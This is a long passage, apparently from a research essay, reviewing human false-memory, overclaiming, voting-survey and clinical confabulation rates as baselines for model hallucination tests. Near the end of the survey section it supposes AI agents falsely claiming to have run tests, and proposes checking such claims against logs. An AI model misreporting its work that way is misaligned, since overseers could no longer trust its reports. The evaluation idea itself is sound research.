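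Students encouraged to say "don't know" also gave about as many correct answers as the others, so the encouragement mostly removed errors. Students who heard nothing about it behaved much like those whom the interviewer had discouraged, and the pattern was similar when a second set of students waited a week before the questions. Saying nothing about "don't know" seems to discourage people from using it, because they assume that an interviewer who asks a question wants an answer. Everyone in the training and warning experiments had permission to abstain, so the 30% rate is probably too low for people who get no such permission. The October 2026 experiments with Llama and Gemma showed that models also respond to an invitation to abstain, so a comparison is unfair if only one side gets it.

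Gombos, Pezdek and Haymond (2011), in *Forced confabulation affects memory sensitivity as well as response bias*, show how much an "I don't know" option can change the figures for answerable questions. Their participants watched a five-minute video of a carjacking and immediately answered 14 questions about things in it and six about things that weren't. One group could circle "I don't know" and the other had to answer every question. On the answerable questions, the group with the option got 28% right and 33% wrong, and left 39% unanswered. The group that had to answer got 49% right and 51% wrong.

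The option to abstain cut errors per question from 51% to 33%, but it didn't lower the error rate per attempt. Of the answers that people chose to give, 54% were wrong, slightly more than in the group that had to answer. The extra answers from that group were right about half the time, as often as the answers that people volunteered. Memory researchers usually expect people who can abstain to hold back their worst answers and become more accurate, but these questions may have been so hard that nobody could tell their good answers from their bad ones.

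The carjacking study can't be used to estimate a rate for unanswerable questions, although it included six. People in the forced group had to answer, so their rate was close to 100% by design. Gombos and colleagues also excluded seven participants, from both groups, who had replied that something in an unanswerable question was not present in the video. Those replies were correct, although they broke the instructions. An evaluator who borrows this design should allow such replies on the answer sheet.

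#### Confidence, and questions about real life

None of these rates separates a confident invention from a hesitant guess. Luna and Martín-Luengo (2017), in *Using the regulation of accuracy to study performance*, come closer. They showed people a crime on film or in slides, then asked multiple-choice questions with five options each. Half the questions lacked the right answer, and participants knew that it would sometimes be missing. For every question, they had to choose an option and rate its chance of being correct, though they could choose three options instead of one. They could then report or withhold their answer.

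The researchers looked at single answers that people reported with 100% confidence. In the first experiment, with 68 students in Turkey, 28% of these answers were to questions that had no right option. In the second, with 51 people in Portugal, 16% were. As a share of the questions without a right option, these false answers come to about 13% in the first experiment and 3% in the second, leaving out questions for which people wrote in their own answer. Both are far below 30%, which suggests that many of the false answers in the burglary experiments were guesses that the students would not have called certain, though the tasks were too different to establish this.

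Films also make people rather passive witnesses. In *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events*, interviewers asked 117 adults in Canada and Australia about an important event in their own lives, such as a wedding or a serious injury. The interviewers slipped in faulty questions, for instance by getting a name wrong or using an obscure word such as "crebrity" (frequency). Participants passed if they corrected the mistake or asked what the word meant. The median pass rate was 50%. Participants who had practised objecting to such questions beforehand passed more often than those who had heard no rules.

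A participant who goes along with a wrong name is behaving like a model that accepts a false premise in a question, though this differs from making something up. The interviewers also asked questions that the participant probably couldn't answer, such as when the last guest left a wedding that the participant had left early. The researchers couldn't mark the answers right or wrong because no one had a record of the wedding. The usable rates therefore come from studies that used films, where the questions are less natural but the answers can be checked.

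#### Setting these rates beside a model's

The rate in these experiments is the share of unanswerable questions that drew a false answer, averaged over people. HalluLens reports the same kind of share for models, but its results aren't comparable with the 30% because the questions give different amounts to work from. People asked about the robbers' destination have seen the robbers, heard them talk and watched them drive off, so a plausible answer comes easily, whereas a question about a "JetPrintIMIO" printer offers only a strange name.

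A fairer test would give the model the same burglary video, or a full written account of it, and ask the same 20 questions in the same words. The model could normally still consult the video or text while answering, whereas the students relied on memories from half an hour earlier. Its rate would therefore need to be well below 30% before anyone could conclude that it was less prone to invention than the students, and not just better informed.

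### Making witnesses invent an answer

Some interviewers press a witness who has already said "I don't know". In experiments that recreate this, the interviewer typically asks about something that was plainly not in the film the witness watched and insists on a reply, so the witness has to make one up. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues, 2001), interviewers confirmed some of these invented answers as correct and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." A week later, participants had false memories of things they had knowingly invented, and had more of them when the interviewer had confirmed the answer. In *Inventing stories* (Chrobak and Zaragoza, 2008), people who had to fabricate entire events later reported them in free recall.

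Psychologists call it forced confabulation when an interviewer makes a witness invent an answer, but a witness who does so under protest isn't offering the answer as true. The witness confabulates in the strict sense only when they later report the invention as something they saw. Similarly, when a test doesn't let a model answer "I don't know", its wrong answers show how well it guesses, but they don't show whether it would have asserted the same things unprompted.

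Pezdek, Sperry and Owens, in *Interviewing witnesses* (2007), asked people the same questions twice, a week apart, and let everyone say "don't know" the second time. Participants were less likely to remember answers they had been forced to give than answers they had given voluntarily. But when they gave the same answer to an unanswerable question both times, they were more confident the second time, whether or not they had been forced to answer the first time. Pezdek, Lam and Sperry (2009), in *Forced confabulation more strongly influences event memory*, found that people repeated a forced answer more often if the question had suggested it than if they had thought of it themselves.

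In the carjacking experiment, Gombos and colleagues brought people back after a week and asked them whether various details had been in the video, including their own earlier mistakes and mistakes other people had often made. Participants accepted 39% of their own wrong answers and 26% of other people's. These figures are for answerable questions and combine the forced and voluntary groups. Some of the gap may have existed from the start, since people presumably gave the wrong answer that seemed most plausible to them.

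The paper's main conclusion, that forcing people to guess damages their memory of the event, is less secure than its title suggests. A week later the forced group was worse at telling real details from false ones, even for questions they had first answered correctly. But the forced group's correct answers included lucky guesses, whereas people in the voluntary group had chosen to give theirs. Weak memories and lucky guesses would be harder to recognise a week later even if forcing had done no harm. Zaragoza's comparison is better evidence of a change in memory, because the same people had invented all the answers and only the interviewer's reaction differed.

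The useful rate in this design is the share of invented answers that a respondent later endorses. To measure it in a model, a tester could require an answer to an unanswerable question, leave that answer in the conversation, and ask many turns later whether the invented detail was in the source. Few benchmarks test this, though a model that treats its own earlier guess as fact could badly mislead a user in a long conversation.

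### False information from someone else

Witnesses also pick up errors from other people. In the standard experiment, participants see an event, receive false information about it, and then answer questions about what they saw. Hundreds of studies have found that some participants report the false information as part of the event, which psychologists call the misinformation effect.

In *Blame Conformity*, Thorley (2015) showed 168 adults a short film in which a woman in a pub buys a stolen camera while another woman sits at the same table. Participants then read a statement supposedly written by another witness. Depending on the group, the statement blamed the buyer, the innocent woman or nobody in particular, and its supposed author was 21 or 82 years old. A week later, participants took a multiple-choice test on who had bought the camera, with "don't know" among the options.

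Just over 40% of those who read the young witness's false statement blamed the innocent woman (about 12 of 28 people). In every other group, under 8% did (at most two people). One of those groups read a nearly identical false statement from the 82-year-old, whom participants rated as less credible and less competent. Most of the effect therefore depended on who people thought had written the statement.

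Other experiments with bystanders give somewhat lower figures. Thorley describes one by Miller and Loftus in which 24% of participants who heard a leading question picked an innocent person as the attacker, compared with 6% of those who had not heard it. People can also make this mistake without a leading question. In a study by Buckhout, 141 students saw someone attack a professor, not knowing that the assault was staged. Seven weeks later, 40% picked the attacker from six photographs and 25% picked a bystander. Any error rate measured after misinformation needs a comparison group that received none, because errors people would have made anyway can be a large part of the total.

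The false information can even appear to come from the witness. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) had 54 people mark on paper how far they agreed with statements about a film of a kidnapping. While each participant filled in the next sheet, an experimenter secretly changed some answers on the previous one. The participants then explained their answers, including the altered ones. Most failed to notice at least some of the changes and justified views they had never expressed. Most of those people later changed their account of the film to match the altered answers, while few changed their account to match answers that had not been altered.

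An earlier online experiment by Cochran and colleagues, which Stille and colleagues describe, did the same with people's choice of a suspect. Of those who didn't notice the switch, 54% later chose someone else, and 57% of that group chose the person the researchers had substituted. That means about 31% of the people who missed the switch later chose the substituted person, so reporting only the 57% would greatly exaggerate the effect.

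Misinformation studies mostly measure the share of people who adopt one planted falsehood. When each person answers a single critical question, as in the pub experiment, this is also the share of answers that repeat the falsehood. People take these errors from a source rather than inventing them, so the errors shouldn't be added to a confabulation rate. The studies do resemble a test in which a model reads an accurate account of an event and then a second document that contradicts it on one point. A tester could vary who supposedly wrote the second document, as Thorley did, and include versions with no false statement. The sticker experiment is even simpler to adapt, because a tester can edit a model's earlier answers in the conversation. However, a person might remember having answered differently, while the model has no separate memory of what it wrote and could detect the change only by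 going back to the source.

### Word lists

Lists of related words easily produce false memories. Someone who hears *bed*, *rest*, *awake*, *tired*, *dream* and other related words will often remember hearing *sleep*, the "critical lure", which wasn't on the list. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read such lists to students and asked them to write down the words they remembered, without guessing. In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words each and recalled the critical lure 40% of the time. In the second, with different students and lists of 15 words, the rate was 55%. Students accepted the lure even more often on recognition tests, where they saw the word and had to judge whether it had been on the list.

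The 40% is the share of lists for which a student recalled the lure. In the first experiment, students also recalled about 65% of the real words, or nearly eight from each list of 12. Recalling the lure on 40% of lists adds an average of 0.4 words per list. Leaving aside other mistakes, false words were therefore about 5% of everything the students wrote down, which is close to the error rate for free recall of real events. The same answers give a rate of 40% or 5%, depending on whether the researcher divides the recalled lures by the number of chances to recall one or by the total number of words written down.

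The choice of list matters at least as much. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists, all built to produce the effect. At least 60% of people falsely recalled *window* and *sleep*, but only 10% falsely recalled *king*. In recognition tests, more than 80% accepted *window* and *sleep*, and 27% accepted *king*. Roediger, Watson and colleagues (2001), in *Factors that determine false recall*, reported false recall rates from 1% to 65% across 55 lists. An evaluator could get almost any human rate in that range by choosing lists, so a comparison is meaningful only if the model sees the same lists as the people did.

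Word lists are easy to give to a model, and a few researchers have done so. The lists test whether related words lead a respondent to report a word that wasn't there, called a lure. They don't show how often a person makes up a fact when asked a question, so a rate from them shouldn't be compared with a hallucination rate from a factual quiz. The closest existing model tests check whether a summary contains something its document only implied, but their rates are per summary rather than per lure.

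### Implanted childhood events

The highest rates come from experiments in which researchers try to persuade adults that something happened to them as children. In the best-known one, *The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995), researchers gave 24 people short descriptions of four childhood events. Relatives had supplied three of them, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall and being rescued by an older person, was false. After two interviews, six people (25%) said they remembered the false event fully or in part. *Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 123 people and preregistered methods, and classified 35% as having a false memory.

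Shaw and Porter (2015), in *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, reported twice that rate. They interviewed 60 students three times each. The interviewer told half of them that in early adolescence they had committed a crime, such as theft or assault, that had brought them into contact with the police. The other half were told about an emotional event that was not a crime. The interviewer encouraged the students to picture what might have happened and said that most people could recover such memories if they tried hard enough. Shaw and Porter concluded that 21 of the 30 students in the crime group (70%) had formed a false memory.

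Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018), in *Deconstructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, objected to the scoring because a student who believes that the crime took place and speculates about it, as the interviewer has asked, can supply many details without remembering anything. When they rescored the same students' statements with a scheme that separates belief from memory, the rate fell from 70% to between 26% and 30%. Shaw's reply, *How Can Researchers Tell Whether Someone Has a False Memory?* (2018), treated the dispute as one between coding strategies. That is reasonable, but people who quoted the 70% as the share who remembered committing a crime were unknowingly relying on the looser strategy.

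A team led by Scoboria used the stricter scheme in *A mega-analysis of memory reports from eight peer-reviewed false memory implantation studies* (2017). They pooled 423 transcripts and coded them all the same way, using criteria such as whether people claimed to remember the event and added details of their own. They classified 30.4% as false memories and a further 23% as cases where the person had accepted the event to some degree. The false-memory rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included details from the person's own life, the researchers asked the person to imagine the event, and they showed no doctored photograph. This was about half again as high as the overall rate, so procedure affected the rate even under the same scoring rule.

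Brewin and Andrews (2017), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, reviewed much of the same literature and reached a lower figure, estimating that 47% of participants in implantation studies had some experience of recollecting the false event but only 15% would be likely to rate it as a full memory. They also warned against assuming that investigators' ratings match participants' own. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2017), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, replied that the true figure is above 15%, and that false memories become richer and more common with each further interview, so a few mild laboratory sessions can't establish the upper limit of people's susceptibility.

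Both sides have a point because they are arguing about different quantities. Brewin and Andrews are right that agreeing that something probably happened is not remembering it, but as Nash and colleagues point out, a percentage from two or three interviews doesn't describe what months of pressure might do. The mall replication reopened the argument. In *Lost in the Mall? Interrogating Judgements of False Memory*, Andrews and Brewin (2024) reanalyzed its data and argued that some participants counted as having false memories may have been recalling a real occasion when they got lost, and that many recalled little of the suggested story. Getting lost is common in childhood, and parents don't always hear about it or remember it, so a relative's word that it never happened is a weaker check than a film.

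An implantation rate is the share of people who come to accept or remember one false event after a determined effort to persuade them. It doesn't measure how many false statements those people make in a day, and no current hallucination benchmark measures anything like it. In the nearest equivalent test for a model, the tester would insist over a long conversation that the model had done something earlier that, according to its records, it had not done, and would count the conversations in which the model agreed and added details. The tester would have to decide beforehand whether agreement alone is enough, because counting agreement alone raised the human figure from under 30% to 70%.

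## Human rates from surveys

Surveys reach larger and more ordinary groups than memory laboratories do. Some surveys have asked about invented laws, authors and mathematical terms, and typically between a tenth and a third of respondents answered as if these were real. Respondents usually tick a box or pick a side and don't have to describe anything, so the results show how readily people accept an invented thing but are much weaker evidence of what they would make up about it.

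### Opinions on laws that don't exist

A fictitious-issue question asks for an opinion on a policy that the researcher has invented. The best-known result is probably a myth. In 1951 the pollster Stanley Payne wrote that 70% of people had taken a position on a "Metallic Metals Act", but the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked into the story and found it apocryphal.

In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which never existed, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. Only about one in ten did so among other respondents, who first heard a "filter", an explicit chance to say they had no opinion. Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion* describes a similar survey by Bishop's team, in which 22% to 25% took a side on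 repealing an invented "1995 Social Security Reform Act".

Schuman and Presser, also in 1980, reported much the same shares from surveys of American adults, about a third without a filter and a tenth with one. They asked whether people favoured or opposed the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Bill, real proposals so obscure that the researchers assumed almost nobody had heard of them. The same can't be assumed of a language model, which may well have read about both. A model may also recognise the Public Affairs Act as a fake, because writers on polling have used it as an example for decades. Testing a model with such questions therefore requires newly invented laws.

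Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, used the method in Britain. In August 2006, the polling firm Ipsos MORI interviewed roughly ten people face to face in each of 210 parliamentary constituencies. Interviewers told half of them that Parliament was considering the Monetary Control Bill, and the other half that it was considering the Agricultural Trade Bill. Neither bill existed in Britain. People chose from a card with five options, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". The card had no "don't know" option, but interviewers recorded that reply if someone volunteered it. 15% of those asked about the monetary bill supported or opposed it, as did 11% of those asked about the agricultural bill.

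These figures are much lower than the American ones partly because of how the researchers counted. Between a fifth and a quarter of people chose "neither support nor oppose", an option the American questions had not offered. Sturgis and Smith left them out because they thought many were registering uncertainty without having to admit ignorance. If they are included, somewhere between 31% and 40% of people picked an answer from the card, about the American rate without a filter. The researchers' reading is plausible, but someone who neither supports nor opposes a bill has still accepted that the bill exists. An evaluator has to decide beforehand how to count "neither", and apply the same rule when a model replies that there are arguments on both sides.

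Pollsters seldom use filters because filters reduce the number of answers they collect. For factual questions, at least, filters seem to hide little real knowledge. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research suggesting that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know" when a question offers that option.

### Claiming to know invented things

Overclaiming tests mix real terms with invented ones, called foils, and ask people how familiar each one is. Each person sees many foils, so the test gives a rate for an individual as well as for a group.

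In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) used a list of 150 items in ten categories, such as historical names, physical sciences and books. Each category had twelve real items and three plausible but made-up ones (foils). People rated their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). In the first study, 137 Canadian students rated 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils above 0.

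The 25% is a generous count, because a rating of 1 may mean little more than that the name seems familiar. A higher cutoff would give a lower rate.

#### Separating knowledge from readiness to say yes

A person can claim many real items because they know a lot or because they say yes to everything. Paulhus and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a method for judging how well someone tells a real signal from noise. It starts with the share of real items that a person claims (the hit rate, H) and the share of foils they claim (the false-alarm rate, F). A function called z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The two scores are then

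accuracy (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

bias = ½ [z(H) + z(F)]

People score high on accuracy when they claim real items and reject foils, and high on bias when they claim a lot of both. Paulhus and colleagues reversed the sign of the usual bias score, c, so that a higher number means a greater readiness to say yes. They calculated both scores at each of the six possible cutoffs on the rating scale and averaged each score across the cutoffs.

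The table works out the scores from the class's average rates at the lowest cutoff, and adds two imaginary respondents.

| Respondent | Real items claimed | Foils claimed | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the first study | 44% | 25% | 0.52 | −0.41 |
| A person readier to say yes | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| A well-read model | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | +0.30 |

The imaginary person claims more foils than the students but is about as good at telling them from real items. The model claims exactly as many foils as the students, but its bias score is much higher because it also correctly claims to know far more real items. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use the bias score as a confabulation rate. Paulhus and colleagues had a good reason to avoid the raw false-alarm rate, since they wanted a measure of personality and that rate often rises and falls with the hit rate. To measure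 how often a respondent claims knowledge of things that don't exist, an evaluator needs the raw rate, along with the hit rate and accuracy. The formulas also break down for a respondent who claims no foils, because z of zero is minus infinity, so the evaluator has to adjust such scores slightly.

#### Do people believe their own claims?

A person who ticks "know it very well" beside an invented name may be lying to show off, which isn't confabulation. Paulhus and colleagues found that students with higher bias scores also scored higher on questionnaires measuring narcissism and honestly held exaggeration of one's own merits. Bias scores had no reliable link with a scale measuring deliberate efforts to impress an audience. This suggests that most students who overclaimed in an ordinary class survey believed what they ticked, though scores on one questionnaire are only weak evidence of what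 answers on another mean.

People can also overclaim on purpose. In another experiment, 76 students filled in a shorter list honestly, then a second list while trying to make the best impression they could. Their bias scores rose on the second list, even though the forms were anonymous and the researchers had told the students about the foils. Any test with a job, grade or bonus at stake may therefore measure deliberate exaggeration as well as sincere error.

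Warning people that some items on a list do not exist lowers their bias scores a little. Among 239 students who rated a 90-item list, those whose cover sheet gave this warning had lower bias scores than those whose cover sheet said that some items were very difficult. But the analysis kept only the warned students who had noticed the warning, with no similar selection in the other group, so some of the difference may be due to the warned group being more attentive.

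#### Invented mathematics

The largest set of overclaiming data comes from the 2012 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. On a questionnaire, students rated how well they knew 16 mathematical terms, using a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Three of the terms, "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction", were made up.

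Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2019), in *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?*, analysed the answers of 40,550 students in nine English-speaking countries. Boys exaggerated their knowledge more than girls in all nine, and students from richer families did so more than those from poorer ones. Average exaggeration was highest in Canada and the United States and lowest in Scotland. The students who exaggerated most also expressed more confidence in their mathematics than others with the same test results.

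These scores are in standard deviations on a combined scale, so they rank groups but don't show what share of the invented terms a typical student claimed. They also depend heavily on the statistical model. In New Zealand, the gap between the richest and poorest quarters of students was 0.62 standard deviations in the 2019 paper, but almost 0.3 in *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2023), which combined the same three answers differently.

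High achievers in mathematics were especially likely to claim to know "proper number", one of the three invented terms, possibly because they mistook it for "real number", which is a genuine concept. In Ireland, the strongest quarter of students at first appeared to overclaim by 0.87 standard deviations more than the weakest quarter. When Jerrim and colleagues allowed for differences between groups in how students responded to that term, the gap fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. A badly chosen foil could easily inflate a model's confabulation rate in the same way, because its training covers many real terms that an invented one might resemble.

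The invented terms seem to correct for something real. Across the 64 countries and regions with results, students' average familiarity with the genuine terms barely correlated with their country's mathematics score (−0.04). After researchers subtracted familiarity with the invented terms, the correlation rose to 0.68.

### Checking answers against records

In a record-check study, researchers ask people about something they have done and then check their answers against official records. Voting is the standard example because American election offices keep public lists that show who voted, but not how they voted.

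Reports on voter turnout studies often give the gap between claimed and actual turnout, which understates how often non-voters answer falsely. Suppose a survey reaches 600 voters and 400 non-voters, and 100 of the non-voters say they voted. Claimed turnout is 70% instead of 60%, a gap of ten points, but 25% of the non-voters, the only people who could make the false claim, made it. Researchers have often found a rate of roughly 25% when they checked answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, against voting records.

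Some of these people misremember. Someone who votes at most elections may recall an earlier trip to the polling station, or the intention to go. In an experiment published in 1999, Robert Belli and colleagues asked people to think back carefully and gave them answer options that included usually voting but not having done so this time. This reduced false claims of voting, particularly among people interviewed longer after the election, as you would expect if memory was partly to blame. But the new wording also made it less embarrassing to admit not voting, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of memory and embarrassment.

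In 2010 Allyson Holbrook and Jon Krosnick reported evidence that people say they voted partly to impress whoever is asking. They used a method that hides each person's answer. One group says how many activities on a list they have done, without saying which, and another group does the same with voting added to the list. The difference between the two averages estimates turnout. Over the telephone, this estimate was well below what people claimed when an interviewer asked them directly, but the method made no such difference in online surveys. Presser had earlier found, using a 1949 survey in Denver, that people who professed more interest in politics also overreported more on several kinds of electoral behaviour.

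No one has established how much of the gap between reported and recorded voting comes from faulty memory and how much from self-presentation, and the shares presumably vary with the interview method and the time since the election. Some of the answers counted as false may be true, because the official records used to check them also contain errors. Matthew Berent, Krosnick and Arthur Lupia have argued that researchers often fail to find the records of people who did vote, because of a misspelt name or an old address, and so count their truthful answers as false.

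### What the false answers mean

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many survey answers are close to random, because people with no view on a policy pick a side at random to avoid appearing ignorant to the interviewer. If that were right, opinions on fictitious laws would show no pattern beyond a general preference for one kind of answer, such as "support".

Answers to these questions do have patterns. In Britain, supporters of the invented monetary bill outnumbered opponents by two to one, while opinion on the agricultural bill was evenly split. Labour voters were significantly more likely than others to support the agricultural bill. Sturgis and Smith suggest that people thought it was about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were much in the news. In the United States, Schuman and Presser found that answers to their obscure questions varied with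 trust in the government, and that respondents' side comments showed they were treating the laws as real. They concluded that respondents make "an educated (though wrong) guess" about the law and then give an honest opinion based on that guess.

An experiment by Fritz Strack, Norbert Schwarz and Michaela Wänke, published in 1991, supports this account. They asked German students about an undefined "educational contribution". Students viewed it more favourably if the previous question was about Swedish government payments to students than if it was about tuition fees in the United States. The students had evidently used the earlier question to work out whether they would receive money or pay it.

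People who answer like this are cooperating with the interviewer, who has just told them that Parliament is considering a bill. In ordinary conversation it would be odd to doubt that. Their error is closer to accepting a false premise than to making something up, although they do have to guess what the bill means, and they don't say that they are guessing.

Some people also give opinions because they want to appear informed. In Britain, the more interested in politics people said they were, the more likely they were to give an opinion on an invented bill. For the agricultural bill, each step up the interest scale raised the odds of an opinion by about 150%, and the link was stronger when the question about interest came first. Someone who has just claimed to follow politics closely may be reluctant to admit they have never heard of a bill. People who did better on a three-question political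 quiz were somewhat less likely to give an opinion, but the effect was statistically reliable only for the agricultural bill.

The interviewers didn't ask those who gave an opinion what they thought the bill was about. They revealed the deception only to people who had admitted ignorance, because Sturgis and Smith thought that telling the others would embarrass them. As a result, nobody knows how many of those who gave an opinion had a definite bill in mind and how many just wanted to get to the next question.

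The 2019 PISA paper's title offers another interpretation, calling teenagers who claimed to know invented terms bullshitters. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech with no concern for whether it is true, but a ticked box can't show whether a student cared about the truth. The researchers dropped the word from the title of the 2023 version, where they also acknowledged that students who claimed to know only one invented term, "proper number", might have misread it in haste.

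#### Careless and bogus respondents

Some false answers come from people who never read the question. Of the roughly 276,000 students who answered the PISA question worldwide, about a fifth reported knowing all 16 terms, which is also what they would report if they ticked the same column all the way down. Jerrim, Parker and Shure tested whether carelessness explained their results for the English-speaking countries. The students who claimed the most invented terms reported as much effort on the test as those who claimed the fewest, and had skipped school no more often. This is reasonable evidence that they weren't giving high answers to everything, but students who ticked boxes at random would have done so on the effort question too.

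The problem is worse in opt-in online panels, which anyone can join to earn rewards. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, estimated in 2020 that 4% to 7% of respondents in these panels were bogus, giving insincere or nonsensical answers, compared with about 1% in panels recruited by post. In 2024 it described a trap question in an opt-in survey about whether respondents held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes. Hardly any of them can have believed it. They were probably clicking through the survey to collect the reward, and answering "yes" often keeps a respondent from being screened out of a paid survey.

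Pew also examined a widely reported poll from December 2023 in which 20% of Americans under 30 appeared to agree that the Holocaust was a myth. When it put the question to a panel recruited by post, 3% agreed. Errors of this size could reverse a comparison between people and a model.

Careless answers inflate the measured rate most when sincere false answers are rare. Suppose that 6% of a sample says yes to everything, and that 2% of the others sincerely claim to know an invented term. The measured rate will be 7.9%, with about three-quarters of it coming from people who weren't paying attention. If the overall rate were 25%, the same careless respondents would account for less than a quarter of it. The Cincinnati and British results are probably less affected, because an interviewer asked the questions and "I've never heard of it" was as quick a reply as any other. A new online study will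 need to exclude careless participants and those who pass the questions to an AI system.

### Setting survey rates beside a model's

The share of foils that people claim to know is the easiest of these results to compare with a model's. The model can rate the same kind of list on the same scale, and the evaluator can apply the same cutoff to both. The students' 25% is a usable starting point for people who haven't been told that the list contains foils, but it comes from one class of Canadian students more than twenty years ago. The evaluator would do better to test new people with new foils, since models may have been trained on the published lists. The evaluator should also search for each invented term first, in case it has a real meaning.

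The 25% isn't comparable to the HalluLens result in which GPT-4o described 42% of invented things as if they were real, because rating a name as faintly familiar is a much smaller step than writing a paragraph about it. The evaluator could make the measures comparable with a follow-up question that asks every respondent, human or model, to define each term they claimed to know, and count an invented term only when the respondent gives a definition. Many people would probably withdraw their claim when asked, and the number who did would be informative.

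Fictitious-issue questions are harder to use. The human figure is the share of people who answered one question, so the model's figure should be the share of many newly invented laws that it treats as real, with and without a filter. Opinions are also hard to score, because "I tend to support it" is neither true nor false and doesn't show what the respondent believes the law would do. Developers often train chatbots to stay out of political arguments, so a model may decline to take a side on the Monetary Control Bill while still treating it as real, and the usual count would record this as an abstention. Asking what the bill would change avoids both problems, because any specific answer is false.

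The record checks used to verify survey answers about voting can also be applied to models that work as agents. These models report on what they have done, for instance that they ran a program's tests before handing it over, and a log shows whether they did. An evaluator could check people's reports of the same kind of work against the same kind of log, then compare the rates of false claims. As with the non-voters, the denominator should be the occasions when the person or model had not done the task, because a claim to have done it can be false only on those occasions.

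## Human rates from clinical tests of confabulation

Clinicians have tests for counting confabulations. The best known has 165 questions, and in one study patients who confabulate gave confabulated answers to about a fifth of them. A baseline needs the rate for healthy people, which is much lower but harder to estimate because most studies test only a few healthy people for comparison with the patients.

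### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in the 1880s, in patients with severe memory loss. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) traces how later writers divided it into types. In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer separated confabulations "of embarrassment", which cover a gap in memory, from dreamlike ones. In 1972 Berlyne called the two kinds "momentary" and "fantastic". The British neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman renamed them "provoked" and "spontaneous" in 1987, and most researchers now use his terms.

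A provoked confabulation is a false answer to a question, while a spontaneous one is a false statement made without prompting, which patients sometimes act on. Kopelman noted that provoked confabulations resemble the mistakes healthy people make on memory tests after a long delay, according to Psychiatric Times' *confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry*.

Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, called patients spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a confabulation, because it is hard to prove that nothing prompted a statement. One 58-year-old woman packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed she had to feed her little boy, though all her children were adults. She added no false words when she tried to recall a word list. Another patient added 37 false words on the same test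 but never confabulated in conversation. The evidence is limited to 16 patients, but it suggests that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders rather than milder and more severe forms of one.

Question-based benchmarks measure only provoked confabulation in models. Models probably come closest to spontaneous confabulation when they are working as agents and act on something they have made up.

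Confabulation is a classic sign of Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* lists other conditions in which it occurs, including burst aneurysms, head injuries, encephalitis, Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia. It is uncommon even among people with brain damage. For *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) looked for spontaneous confabulators at a Spanish hospital that treated about 500 brain-injured patients over two years, and recruited 24.

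### How the Confabulation Battery works

Gianfranco Dalla Barba introduced the Confabulation Battery in 1993. *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2016) describes a version with 15 questions in each of 11 categories. The examiner asks the questions in mixed order.

| Category | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Personal facts | Age, address, number of children |
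| Personal episodes | Particular events in the patient's past |
| Orientation | The date, the time and where the patient is |
| Word meanings | Definitions, taken from an intelligence test |
| Recent public knowledge | People and events in the news in the last ten years |
| Public knowledge, 1940 to 1990 | What happened in Paris in May 1968, for example |
| History before 1900 | What happened in 1789, for example |
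| Public future | The next decade's most important medical breakthrough, for example |
| Personal future | What the patient will do tomorrow, for example |
| "Don't know", general | What Marilyn Monroe's father did, for example |
| "Don't know", personal | What the patient did on 13 March 1985, for example |

The examiner scores each answer as correct, wrong, "I don't know" or a confabulation. Relatives supply the facts for checking answers about personal episodes. The two "don't know" categories contain questions that a healthy person shouldn't be able to answer, so "I don't know" counts as correct there.

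Only questions about the date and time have a fixed rule for telling a wrong answer from a confabulation. An answer to one of these questions is a confabulation if it is off by more than five years, one season, two months, ten days of the month, three days of the week or four hours. For all other questions, the raters judge whether the answer is slightly distorted (wrong) or very far from the truth (a confabulation). Questions about the future have no correct answer in the usual sense, but an answer can still contradict the patient's situation, as when a patient who was in hospital and using a wheelchair said he was going to work the next day.

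Dalla Barba and colleagues admit that the dividing line is arbitrary, yet their four raters agreed on every answer, which is surprising for such a subjective rule. The study doesn't mention hiding from the raters which answers came from patients, and an answer like the one about going to work would have been a strong clue anyway.

The rule also classifies answers by the size of the error, regardless of where the answer came from or how sure the patient was. If a patient confidently gives a year that is three years out, the answer counts as wrong, not as a confabulation. A comparison with a model should therefore count wrong answers and confabulations together.

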